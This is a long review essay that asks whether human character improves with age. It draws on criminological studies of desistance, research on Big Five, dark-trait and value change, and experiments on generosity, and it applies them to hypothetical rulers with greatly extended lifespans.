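In 1980 and 1981 the sociologist Neal Shover interviewed 50 ageing thieves about why they had changed. *Age and the Changing Criminal Behavior of Ordinary Property Offenders* (Shover, 1983) concentrates on 36 of them, robbers, burglars and thieves who had seldom made more than a few hundred dollars from a crime. On average they were 51 and had spent 11 years in prison. Shover took whoever he could find, so the proportions in his sample don't generalise, but the reasons the men gave are unusually direct evidence about motive.

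Of the 30 ordinary thieves who were not in prison, 27 described at least one of four changes in outlook: seeing their younger selves as foolish; feeling that time was running out; wanting less money and recognition than before and more peace, often with their grandchildren; and being tired. Seven of the 30 also credited a relationship, usually with a woman, and five credited a satisfying job.

Very few of the reasons Shover quotes are moral ones. The men's usual word was "dumb" or "stupid", and they mostly regretted the years they had lost. When they were young, they had given those years little thought. One recalled thinking that getting only five years for a robbery wouldn't matter, because he knew he could "knock five years out". At 45, another said the years he had left were "a lot more precious to me than when I was 25 or 30".

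A man of 45 who expects to live to 75 loses a third of his remaining life to a ten-year sentence, while a woman who doesn't age and has a thousand years ahead loses 1 per cent of hers. Courts could hand out longer sentences, and a permanent loss of freedom would be a far worse prospect for her than for him. But the thieves had placed little value on their time when they had the most of it left.

Having less time left didn't make everyone more careful. Some of the men Shover studied decided that it was too late to make anything of their lives and that they had nothing to lose. A divorced man of 56 who had been out of prison for several years robbed a bank with little effort to hide his identity, insisted on pleading guilty, and was pleased to get 20 years.

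Of the four changes, the lesson that petty theft is a dead end seems the most likely to last, because it comes from experience and would persist as long as the men remembered it. Some of their tiredness was with prison, and could recur. Some was physical; one man said that age had made him weak. It is harder to predict whether their lower ambitions would last. The men's views of what was worth having had really changed, but their ambitions also reflected how little a 55-year-old with a long record could still hope for. If such a man regained his youth and had three more centuries to live, he may start wanting things again.

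The lesson also depends on having failed. Shover's longer report on the same project includes thieves who had made good money, and they tended to adjust. Some saved enough to retire, and others moved into the background and found jobs for younger men to do. Shover quotes an English thief, from a book published in 1962, who had "no intention of going straight" but now wanted three-to-one odds of getting away with it, where he used to accept even odds. He went back to prison several times. A ruler who took power by force and kept it has spent years learning the opposite of what the petty thieves learned, and more years in power would presumably make him more confident.

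### Becoming someone else

A fourth group of theories attributes quitting crime to a change in how offenders see themselves. Raymond Paternoster and Shawn Bushway argue that people quit when they foresee a "feared self", the person they will be in ten years if they carry on. Shadd Maruna, who interviewed offenders in Liverpool, found that those who had quit talked as if they were in charge of their lives, while those still offending talked as if crime happened to them. Of all the accounts, this one seems the most likely to involve a change of values.

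For the Sheffield Desistance Study, Bottoms and Shapland recruited 113 men who were about 20 years old and had an average of eight convictions each, and interviewed them up to four times over about three years. Most first interviews took place in custody. During the study 80 per cent of the men were convicted again, but the average rate of recorded offences fell from 8.2 to 2.6 per year at liberty.

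Most of the men held conventional values from the start, so their values hardly needed to change. Asked at the first interview what kind of person they would like to become, they overwhelmingly described going straight, being a family man and living a normal life. At the time, they were committing about eight recorded offences for every year they were free. Some were probably telling the interviewer what he wanted to hear, but not all of them did. A man the researchers call Zed said that people shouldn't get arrested for fighting, since animals don't.

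So the men committed less crime mainly because they began to act on aims they already had. Kevin, who had kept getting drunk and hitting people, found a girlfriend who didn't drink much and stopped going to the pub. Len, sick of sleeping rough, moved back in with his mother and stayed home every night to avoid his old friends. Money was the main difficulty. The four obstacles the men named most often were a lack of money, a lack of work, chances to get money easily, and the excitement of crime.

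This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about long-lived people with bad records, since it suggests that people can hold decent aims through years of terrible behaviour. But the men's aims were mostly about their own lives. John, who was 20 and had lost his home and his mother's affection through drugs and burglary, wanted to be "trustworthy" and "hardworking". In the same interview he said he regretted none of his crimes and was not sorry for his victims. His case shows that someone can want to be respectable without caring about the people he has robbed.

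By the fourth interview he had something of the second as well, and said he felt sorry for the people whose homes he had burgled. Bottoms and Shapland hypothesize that young adulthood prompts people to take stock and ask what sort of life they want, and that this explains part of the decline in offending that marriage and jobs do not. If they're right, people with very long lives might take stock again whenever one way of living ended, though this wouldn't necessarily lead them in the same direction. John's alternatives at 20 were prison and the street, which made a respectable life look attractive, but a person with money and admirers could take stock and conclude that everything was going well.

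### Giving up an act and rejecting it

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as desistance. In the opening chapter of the National Institute of Justice's *Desistance From Crime* (2021), Michael Rocque defines it as a decline in criminality rather than in crimes, so someone who is still offending can be desisting. People can also stop offending without such a decline. Laub and Sampson ask whether a man who has stopped stealing, but drinks heavily, gambles and avoids work, has changed in any way that matters other than legally.

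In 1995, Daniel Nagin, Farrington and Moffitt reported on a group of such men in the London study, whose convictions had ended by their early twenties. At 32 they had work records as good as those of men who had never been convicted, and they got on better with their wives than the chronic offenders did. But in interviews they admitted that they still got into fights, used drugs, drank heavily and committed crimes. They seem to have given up the offences that could lose them a job or a marriage and continued some of the others.

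One of the men Shover interviewed said he wouldn't risk his freedom for a few thousand dollars, because he now earned that in a year. But if he had the chance to take a large enough sum and thought he could get away with it, he would try. Until such a chance came, no one could have learned this from his record. Shover adds that several of the other men felt the same way.

A researcher could tell such a man from one who has decided that stealing is wrong only by watching who declines to do harm when it would be safe and profitable. People with great power often get such chances, but ex-prisoners seldom do, so the follow-up studies contain very little evidence of this kind.

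John's case suggests that stopping crime can lead a person to reject it. His remorse came after he had begun to change his life, and Bottoms and Shapland say that this was common: new routines took shape first, and a harsher judgement of the past often came with them. They argue that even a crude tactic like Len's staying indoors can become a habit and eventually a virtue. Three years is too short to know whether the change lasts. These men also started to change because their lives were going badly. Len was homeless, Kevin was sick of going in and out of jail, and John had nothing good to say about his life. A person whom nobody can evict, jail or leave may never start to change.

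## How personality changes across adult life

Most adults have no police record to track, so psychologists study whether people mellow by asking them how well statements such as "I worry a lot" describe them. They turn the answers into scores on the Big Five traits. People high in neuroticism worry easily and have unsteady moods. Extraverts are sociable, active and assertive, and people high in openness are curious and like new ideas. The other two traits, conscientiousness and agreeableness, matter most to anyone who hopes that long-lived people would be reliable and kind.

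Psychologists expect adult personality to develop according to the maturity principle. *Personality Development*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, defines this principle as an increase with age in the traits people need to perform adult roles effectively. The main ones are conscientiousness and emotional stability, and most psychologists also include agreeableness.

### Gains in early adulthood

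*Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) supplied much of the evidence for this principle. This meta-analysis pooled results from 92 samples of people who had taken personality tests more than once. People became more conscientious, more emotionally stable and more socially dominant, or readier to take charge, especially between the ages of 20 and 40. Agreeableness, which includes kindness, changed measurably only in old age.

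*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues, updated the 2006 estimates with newer studies covering 242,542 people. It also found that people became more mature, and that they changed fastest at around age 20. The total change over a lifetime was slightly smaller than estimated in 2006, except that emotional stability rose more, and more consistently.

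*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures. It combines eight long-running surveys from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 participants, and estimates the average score at every age from 15 to 90.

| Trait | Difference between ages 15 and 90 (SD) | Sum of all year-to-year changes, up or down (SD) |
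|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 |

Self-reported agreeableness shows the smallest difference, a rise of 0.22 SD over 75 years. This modest rise would take someone from the middle of the group to above about 59 per cent of it. Over the same ages, the score for limitations caused by poor health rose far more, by almost 2 SD.

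The right-hand column shows that the averages don't move in a straight line. Conscientiousness moves by almost 2 SD in total but ends only about half an SD above where it began. Some of this movement is probably noise, because the total counts rises and falls alike, so random errors in the yearly averages add up instead of canceling out.

Even the left-hand column depends on an assumption of the kind Bell warned about. Wright and colleagues assumed that birth cohorts and survey years could cause irregular ups and downs, but not a steady trend. If each generation had been slightly more agreeable than the one before, that trend would have appeared in their results as an effect of age, making ageing look less beneficial than it is.

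### Why another large analysis found declines

*Trajectories of Big Five Personality Traits* (Graham, Weston and colleagues, 2020) reports a gloomier result. The researchers fitted the same statistical model to each of 16 longitudinal samples, with more than 60,000 participants in total, and pooled the results. Conscientiousness, extraversion and openness declined. Agreeableness rose in five of the 11 samples that measured it, fell in two and showed no clear change in four. The declines were slow. In an earlier version of the analysis, with 14 samples, traits fell by about 1 to 2 per cent a decade, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

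Most of the disagreement comes from the ages of the people studied. Graham and colleagues studied mainly middle-aged and older people, and participants in one Berlin study averaged 85 when it began. The gains that Roberts and colleagues reported came mostly before age 40. A straight line fitted to data from people in the second half of life will miss a rise that happened in the first half.

Graham and colleagues also separated people who were under 60 at their first test from those who were older. Conscientiousness rose somewhat in the younger group and fell in the older one. Agreeableness rose in the younger group and then levelled off or fell. Neuroticism declined until about 60 and then levelled off, with signs of a rise late in life. This evidence suggests that people mature, but only slowly by middle age, and that some of the change reverses after 60.

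Age can't explain every discrepancy. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 adults of Mexican origin for 12 years, testing them up to six times. Half were under 38 at the start, an age at which the maturity principle predicts improvement. All five traits fell slightly, which fits the principle for neuroticism but contradicts it for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Most earlier research had covered middle-class, well-educated White people in the United States and western Europe, so the principle may describe them better than it describes other people.

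The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack doubts that average trait levels change much after young adulthood. On his blog, Replication Index, he describes the 2006 meta-analysis as a patchwork of mostly small, short studies. If conscientiousness rises by half an SD over 40 years, a ten-year study has to detect a change of only about 0.12 SD, which a small sample can't do reliably. In *Personality Change in the MIDUS* (2019), he cites an older study of 1,779 people who took a personality test at ages 39 to 45 and again nine years later. Their average scores hardly changed, with every trait except agreeableness falling slightly.

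Schimmack also reanalysed 12 years of data from a German panel and found no significant personality change (*Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years*, 2019). Graham and colleagues used the same panel and found that conscientiousness rose, so the choice of statistical model affects the result. Schimmack's objection is strongest for middle age, when even researchers who think personality changes expect little change. *The Myth of Lifelong Personality Development* (2021), also on Replication Index, quotes a review by Costa, McCrae and Löckenhoff that describes the trends as "modest", at about a tenth of a standard deviation per decade.

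Some of the likely causes of personality change after 60 are specific to old age, which matters for life extension. Graham and colleagues suggest that retirees no longer need the habits their careers demanded, that older people narrow their social circles to those they care about most, and that illness and approaching death make them more anxious. A woman of 200 with a young body and a full-time job would have less reason to decline in these ways. That would let her keep what she had gained by middle age, but it wouldn't make her gain more, since the average person had almost stopped improving well before retirement.

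### How far individuals depart from the average

*Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019), by Rodica Damian and colleagues, compared the answers that 1,795 Americans gave in high school with their answers 50 years later. Traits had moved by half a standard deviation on average, generally towards maturity. Depending on the trait, between 20 and 60 per cent of people had changed by more than measurement error could explain, so for some traits most people showed no detectable change.

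*Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a meta-analysis of 229 longitudinal studies and 230,492 people, found that the way people change varies for every trait and at every age, most of all in childhood. The variation was greatest for neuroticism and smallest for openness and agreeableness. Agreeableness therefore seems unlikely to change much in most people, because the average rises little and few people move far from the average path.

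People also differed more in how much they changed when more time had passed between tests. This counts against set-point models, in which events move people away from a personal baseline and they gradually return to it. It also limits what averages can tell us about any one person. People may diverge more the longer they live, so an average gain of a fifth of an SD would tell us very little about a ruler who had been changing in his own way for three hundred years.

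### Genes, adult roles and life events

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who developed one of the standard Big Five questionnaires, argue that traits mature on a timetable set mainly by genes. If they are right, people everywhere should change at similar ages, whatever they are doing at the time. Brent Roberts, who led the 2006 meta-analysis, and others attribute maturation to investment in adult roles. For example, a new employee who gets into trouble for oversleeping might buy an alarm clock and, after some years, become a more punctual person. This theory predicts that people will mature earlier where they start work and families earlier. A looser theory attributes maturation to particular events, such as a wedding or a divorce, and predicts a visible change around each one.

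Twin studies can test whether genes contribute to differences in how people's personalities change. Researchers compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins change more alike, genes probably contribute to those differences. Twin studies can't test whether genes also set a timetable that everyone shares, because a shared timetable would create no differences between people. For example, almost all children go through puberty for plainly biological reasons, but a twin study can only show why some reach it before others.

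Personality becomes more stable between childhood and adulthood. Daniel Briley and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2014) pooled 24 longitudinal studies with 21,057 pairs of siblings, including twins, and traced most of this increase in stability to people's environments. Adults' personalities seem to stay stable partly because their circumstances do, which is a reason to be careful about predicting the personality of someone whose circumstances might change completely every century.

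Comparisons between countries test the shared timetable more directly. In 1999 McCrae and colleagues compared age groups in Germany, Italy, Portugal, Croatia and South Korea. In general, middle-aged people were more agreeable and conscientious than people aged 18 to 21, and the researchers took this as support for a universal process of maturing. Yet in South Korea in the early 1980s, people in their late thirties had the highest arrest rate for assault of any age group. Both findings can be true, since only a tiny minority of people get arrested. But an increase in average agreeableness doesn't guarantee that middle-aged people will commit less violence than the young.

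In 2013 Bleidorn and colleagues tested the two theories against each other with online questionnaires from 884,328 young adults in 62 countries. In nearly every country, older participants were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, as McCrae and Costa would expect. But the differences appeared at younger ages in countries where people took on adult responsibilities earlier, as the theory of adult roles predicts.

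This is good but not conclusive evidence that roles affect the timing. Countries where people start work early also differ from the others in wealth, schooling and much else, and the study did not follow its volunteer respondents over time. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such samples. Among people who took the test on the same website, openness was lower at older ages in 1998–2000 but higher at older ages in 2003–2009. The age trends for agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism were consistent.

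If roles shape personality, it should change when people take them on. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) combined 44 studies of ten events, with 121,187 participants. The largest effect on any Big Five trait was a rise of 0.28 SD in conscientiousness after a first job, though that estimate came from only 612 people. Conscientiousness also rose by 0.15 SD when people began a relationship, and emotional stability rose by 0.16 SD around graduation. Openness fell by 0.18 SD after marriage. Neither having a child nor retiring had a clear effect on conscientiousness.

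None of the ten events reliably changed agreeableness. Average scores showed no clear increase after people became parents or lost a spouse, although these events are often said to make people more compassionate and may do so for some.

Two-thirds of the studies had no comparison group. People who start a first job are usually in their late teens or twenties, when conscientiousness tends to rise anyway, so a rise measured after they start work could be ordinary maturing rather than an effect of the job. Bühler and colleagues found broadly similar results in studies with and without comparison groups, which eases this concern. But the average gap between tests was about two and a half years, and the effect of a role that changes people slowly over decades would look small in studies this short.

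None of the three explanations is sufficient by itself. Some process common to most societies seems to make people steadier in their twenties. The demands of adult life seem to affect how early this happens, and single events contribute little. Personality could therefore change in several different ways in people whose bodies had stopped ageing.

If a biological timetable drives personality maturation, the effect of life extension depends largely on when treatment starts and whether it stops the timetable as well as the damage of old age. Someone whose body stayed at 25 might miss the maturation that normally happens between 25 and 40, and keep a 25-year-old's temperament for centuries. Someone held at 50 would keep nearly all the gains of maturation and avoid the reversals of old age. Neither person would mature further over the centuries.

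If adult roles cause people to mature, people whose bodies stayed 25 would keep maturing as long as they had jobs. But people who expected to live to 500 might study until 60 and put off having children until 150, and so mature later. People would presumably also adapt to the roles they had. Having to please a boss teaches people patience and tact, but they would have little need of either after a hundred years without a boss.

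The effects of life events are harder to project. The largest effect that Bühler and colleagues found on any Big Five trait came from a first job, which can happen only once, and nobody knows how a fortieth job would affect personality. The effects of good and bad events could also cancel each other out.

### Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy

People who are merely blunt and people who enjoy cruelty can both score low on agreeableness, so psychologists measure three darker traits separately. Narcissists think they are superior and want admiration. Machiavellians manipulate other people strategically. Psychopaths are impulsive and antisocial, and lack empathy or remorse.

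Narcissism has the best long-term evidence. *Development of narcissism across the life span* (2024), a meta-analysis by Ulrich Orth, Samantha Krauss and Mitja Back, covers 51 samples and 37,247 people. It distinguishes an agentic form (feeling superior and craving admiration), an antagonistic form (arrogance, exploiting others and lack of empathy) and a neurotic form (touchiness and being easily shamed). Between the ages of 8 and 77, the agentic form fell by 0.28 standard deviations, the antagonistic form by 0.41 and the neurotic form by 0.55. The agentic form, which fell least, is the one most closely linked to seeking status. Some of the decline in each form came before adulthood.

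Rank-order stability was moderate to high, and for antagonistic narcissism it levelled off at about 0.52 over long periods. Many people can therefore become more antagonistic even though the average falls, and these figures allow a rough estimate of how many. If scores follow a bell curve and are equally spread out at both ages, the change from age 8 to 77 has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.52)), or about 0.98. An average fall of 0.41 then leaves roughly a third of people more antagonistic at 77 than they were at 8.

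Evidence on Machiavellianism is thinner. *Younger adults show higher levels of Machiavellianism and psychopathy* (Dolan, 2025) reports a survey of 1,079 Brazilians aged 18 to 81. Older groups scored much lower than younger ones on Machiavellianism and somewhat lower on psychopathy, while narcissism hardly differed. Even among people with high scores for dark traits, the older ones were less extreme, with about the same level of psychopathy as young adults in the low-scoring category.

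The survey was cross-sectional, so it can't separate the effects of age from those of generation. The researcher Bruno Bonfá-Araujo suggests that young adults may manipulate more because they face fierce competition for jobs and status. If so, the difference depends on a person's position, and someone who had to compete for power for two centuries might stay as manipulative as he was at 20. A person who no longer wants promotion can also sincerely disagree with the statement "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" because he needs to get his way less often.

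For psychopathy, it matters whether callousness fades with age or only impulsiveness does. Timothy Harpur and Robert Hare (1994) assessed 889 male prisoners aged 16 to 70 with Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which trained raters complete from interviews and files. Older prisoners scored lower than young prisoners on the items for an impulsive, antisocial lifestyle, but about the same on those for callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. This fits Martin Sellbom's view that the worst people don't mellow, but is far from proving it. The study compared different men at each age, and those still in prison at 65 may have been unusually callous to begin with. The checklist also covers a man's whole history, so it detects recent personality change poorly.

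Few researchers have followed the same adults for long. Daniel Blonigen and colleagues (2006) estimated psychopathic traits in Minnesota twins at 17 and again at 24. Impulsive and antisocial tendencies fell, while fearless dominance, a mixture of social boldness and resistance to stress, stayed level on average. However, the study covered only seven years, and fearless dominance isn't the same as callousness. The studies agree that impulsiveness falls, but neither shows that callousness does.

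If callousness persists, the decline in impulsiveness is not reassuring. An impulsive psychopath of 20 starts fights and goes to prison, but the same man with his impulses under control could plan, wait and keep a job, and would be much more likely to gain power over other people. Physical ageing may also explain part of the improvement in impulsive conduct, as Bonfá-Araujo's team acknowledges, and if so, a treatment that stopped ageing would prevent that part of the improvement.

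### Mature traits in the service of bad causes

The textbook definition of maturity is having the traits that make people effective in adult roles, whether or not those roles are worth performing. For example, running a secret police force well requires being organised, calm under pressure and good with colleagues, so someone who does it well would count as mature under this definition.

Conscientiousness is particularly easy to mistake for virtue because it combines several narrower tendencies. *Within-Trait Heterogeneity in Age Group Differences in Personality Domains and Facets* reviews studies showing that these tendencies can differ with age in opposite directions. In one study, older people were more dutiful than younger people but strove less for achievement. In two other samples, older people reported more impulse control and industriousness, but not more orderliness. Impulse control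 probably prevents some harm. Dutifulness, the tendency to meet one's obligations, can help or hurt depending on what the obligations are and who imposes them.

Agreeableness is closer to a moral quality, since agreeable people are on average more considerate and trusting. But it has the weakest evidence of improvement of any trait, and it need not rise when conscientiousness does. The students in *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* became more conscientious over four years of college but no more agreeable. Being agreeable also involves avoiding conflict, which can mean going along with whoever is in charge.

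*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue et al., 2015) found that more conscientious and agreeable people were willing to give a stranger what they believed were stronger electric shocks when told to. A French team had restaged Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s as a fake television game show, in which a presenter ordered contestants to give increasingly strong shocks. Eight months later, Laurent Bègue and colleagues telephoned 66 of the contestants and measured their personalities, presenting the call as an unrelated opinion poll.

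In this study of 66 people, agreeableness and conscientiousness, two traits that psychologists treat as signs of maturity, went together with a greater willingness to hurt someone when asked. The sample is small, so the result needs repeating, and in most of life it is surely better to be surrounded by agreeable and conscientious people than by their opposites. But if officials who lived for centuries became steadily more mature in this sense, a cruel ruler might find them easier to use.

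## How values, political attitudes and generosity change across adult life

Knowing a person's temperament doesn't tell us what they want, but psychologists can ask them directly. In most of the studies below, people rate how important goals such as equality, an exciting life or national security are as guiding principles in their lives, then rate the same goals again years later. Some may answer in ways that make them look good, but those who do so at 25 probably still do at 45, so the change between the two sets of answers is somewhat more trustworthy than either set alone.

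### Schwartz's ten values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people everywhere share ten basic values because they have the same needs, but that they rank those values differently. Most research on values now uses his scheme, which sorts the ten into four groups.

| Group | Values | What people who hold them prize |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of those close to them; the welfare of everyone, and of nature |
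| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Control over people and resources; personal success |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Independent thought and action; excitement; pleasure |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and order; self-restraint; custom |

Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, it is hard to dominate people and also put their welfare first. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which people's values changed in line with this arrangement. When one value became more important to someone, the opposing values tended to become less important.

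The contrast between self-enhancement and self-transcendence matters most to anyone worried about a long-lived ruler. Universalism is more reassuring in a ruler than benevolence, because benevolence covers only the people one is close to, and a mafia boss who adores his family could score high on it.

Some people rate every value as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. The resulting scores show how much each value matters to someone relative to their other values. If a man loses interest in excitement, his universalism score will therefore rise slightly, even if he cares about strangers as much as before.

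### What happens to values after 20

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. They estimated a yearly rate of value change for each of four generations. Multiplying these rates by 12 gives the approximate change over the whole study. The changes reported here are for women without higher education, in points on a seven-point scale.

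| Value | Aged about 21 at the start | About 37 | About 54 | About 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.14 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Universalism | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Power | −0.43 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Security | +0.36 | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Stimulation | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.17 | +0.10 |

The youngest people changed most, and in the direction optimists would hope for. The changes shrink from left to right, and none in the last column is distinguishable from zero.

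The fall in power, which looks like the most encouraging result in the table, rests on a single item, "social recognition". Someone who stops caring about recognition may still like giving orders. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the same survey in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, but they counted that item as a sign of achievement and did not measure power. The youngest column describes only 106 people, and the whole sample was the 24 per cent of the original participants who answered every time.

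Smallenbroek and Stanciu used far more of the participants, 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. Universalism rose by about 0.02 SD a year and was the only value that kept rising at every age in both sexes. Achievement and stimulation each fell by about 0.015 SD a year on average. Benevolence did not change overall, because it rose among younger adults and fell among older ones, which fits poorly with the idea that people keep getting kinder as they age.

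The steady rise in universalism is the most encouraging finding in this literature for anyone who hopes that long lives would improve people. But it comes from one decade in one country, the Netherlands, and it could be a period effect, meaning that Dutch people of all ages came to care more about equality and peace. Smallenbroek and Stanciu adjusted for unemployment and economic growth, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of age and period.

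*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses German data that cover longer stretches of life. It compares a group of peace activists surveyed for 18 years with a national sample covering 26 years. Both groups were in their mid-forties by the end. Self-transcendence had risen by about 0.2 SD among the activists and 0.3 SD in the national sample, and self-enhancement had fallen. Conservation had risen more than self-transcendence. However, the national survey measured conservation by how much people valued a happy partnership and having children, so part of that rise may just reflect people valuing family life more once they have families.

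In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) asked more directly about selfishness. They surveyed 864 adults in the United States, with an average age of 36, up to four times over three years. Materialism fell, and so did "unmitigated self-interest", the belief that one's own interests are the main source of good in life. Loyalty to the group rose, including a form of it that accepts hierarchy. Group loyalty is better than selfishness in most settings, but it would also be useful to a dictator.

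Studies disagree about whether people come to want less power. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 young Italians for eight years, starting in their twenties. The participants came to value power more and achievement less. They also came to value self-transcendence more, as in the other studies. Both this study and the Dutch one have weaknesses, so it is unclear whether the desire for power fades in early adulthood, let alone later.

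Cross-sectional comparisons usually find that older people are less self-centred than younger people. For *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders over three years and found that older adults put more weight on other people's welfare, and younger adults more on status and power. It is less clear whether individuals moved in that direction during the study, and they probably changed little in three years. Leijen and colleagues cite the study as showing a rise in self-transcendence, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite it as showing a fall.

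Age is only weakly linked to values. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 80,814 people who took an online quiz to find out which Star Wars character they resembled. Given the values of two random participants, its models picked the older one 56 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on how detailed the answers were, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With other values held constant, people who valued power more tended to be slightly older, and those who valued benevolence and universalism more tended to be slightly younger. Participants were mostly in their twenties and chose to take the quiz, so the direction of these differences deserves less weight than the finding that the link is weak.

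### How far people keep their own values

A ruler's subjects care more about his values than about the population average. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between people's scores in 2008 and 2020, averaged across the values, was only 0.44. On its face, that means people's rankings relative to one another changed a great deal.

But the correlation had already fallen to 0.53 after one year. If people had been drifting steadily away from their starting points, most of the drop would have come later. Few people change their values much in a year, so the early drop is probably mostly noise from hasty answers, passing moods and short questionnaires. If there was about as much noise each year, dividing the 12-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.53 removes it and gives a correlation of roughly 0.83 for the remaining 11 years. By that rough estimate, people largely keep their places relative to one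 another.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu's figures fit this reading. They emphasise that about half of all the variation in people's scores came from the same person answering differently at different times, but differences between people in their long-run trends accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent. Most of the movement in people's scores was fluctuation, with little lasting change.

The values people hold most strongly may be the hardest to change. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) measured the values and personality traits of 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. A value was more stable in people who ranked it highly, while a personality trait was about equally stable at high and low levels. Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it. If so, a man who values power above all else and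 exercises it every day is unlikely to lose interest in it. However, two years is a short time to test this, and nobody has tested it in people who hold great power.

### Do adults keep changing their minds?

Many social scientists think people form their political and moral outlook in late adolescence and early adulthood and change it much less afterwards. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick called this the impressionable-years hypothesis. It explains why generations differ, since each lives through different events, such as a war or an economic boom, while its members' views are still forming.

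The hypothesis could be true for several reasons. Young people may be open because they have few opinions to defend, or because their brains are still maturing. They also change their surroundings more than they ever will again, and later settle among friends, colleagues and spouses who agree with them. A woman of 200 would have had a very long time to form opinions. But if stable surroundings keep people's views fixed, a new career in a new country every 50 years might loosen hers repeatedly.

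Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test of whether adults really update their views. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer in 2006 that courts are too lenient, and in 2008 that they are about right. If she has changed her mind, the 2008 answer is the one to use in predicting what she will say in 2010, and the 2006 answer adds nothing. If she has a settled view and her answers wobble around it, the two earlier answers are equally useful. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities in one equation:

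expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

α is a constant, β is how strongly earlier answers predict later ones, and φ is the share of the weight on the more recent answer. φ is 1 if people fully update and 0.5 if they have a settled baseline. They estimated φ for 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart.

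The results were mixed but fit somewhat better with the idea that people return to a settled baseline. Most of the change was temporary. Lasting change was more common among younger people, and more common in public behaviour and on high-profile issues than in private attitudes.

This is good evidence about how individuals differ over four years, but weaker evidence about a lifetime. If everyone becomes slightly more tolerant at the same rate, the shift changes α but not φ, so the test can't detect it. Slow individual change would also be hard to detect. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that the case for settled views relies on short panels, while longer ones show change after major life transitions. Using six long-running panels, Lersch proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but people can still adapt later.

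A few studies have tracked political attitudes for longer. David Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing (2020) used interviews with Americans from 1965, when they were in their last year of high school, to 1997, when they were about 50. Their party loyalties and political views were remarkably stable. Among those who did change, more liberals became conservative than conservatives became liberal, so the saying that people move right with age has some truth but is exaggerated.

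People can also come to look more conservative without changing their views. A man who held average views on the role of women in 1965 and never revised them was well to the right of the average by 1997. A shift to the right or left is also not in itself a moral decline or improvement. Still, political attitudes seem to follow partly from values. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that values influenced later attitudes on matters such as marriage and income inequality more than attitudes influenced values, though the effects were small.

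### Generosity in experiments

Experiments with money are a useful check on what people report about themselves. In a common one, the dictator game, a participant receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger. Erika Sparrow and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 studies of giving by younger and older adults and found that the older groups were more generous by about 0.6 SD. That would put the average older person ahead of about 73 per cent of the younger ones. The difference is much bigger than any of the changes in self-transcendence described above.

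A gap this large may overstate how much generosity grows with age, because the comparisons are cross-sectional and the young participants are often students. Ten dollars matters more to a student than to a pensioner who owns a house. An 80-year-old also has fewer years left to spend the money, and may want to buy fewer things. Year of birth could contribute too, and so could recruitment, since pensioners who volunteer for psychology experiments are probably more helpful than most.

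Patricia Lockwood and colleagues (2021) partly avoided the money problem by asking for physical effort. They offered 95 younger and 92 older adults credits for squeezing a hand grip, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for someone else. The younger adults worked harder for themselves than for the other person. The older adults were more willing than the younger to work for someone else, and squeezed equally hard for both. Having little use for money might make older adults less willing to work for it, but it doesn't explain why they would work harder than younger adults to earn it for a stranger.

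So some of the difference is probably real generosity, but it may not extend equally to everyone. Jo Cutler and colleagues (2021) analysed a COVID-19 pandemic survey that asked more than 46,000 people in 67 countries how they would divide a hypothetical sum between themselves, a charity in their own country and an international one. Older people said they would give away more, but they also favoured their own country more strongly.

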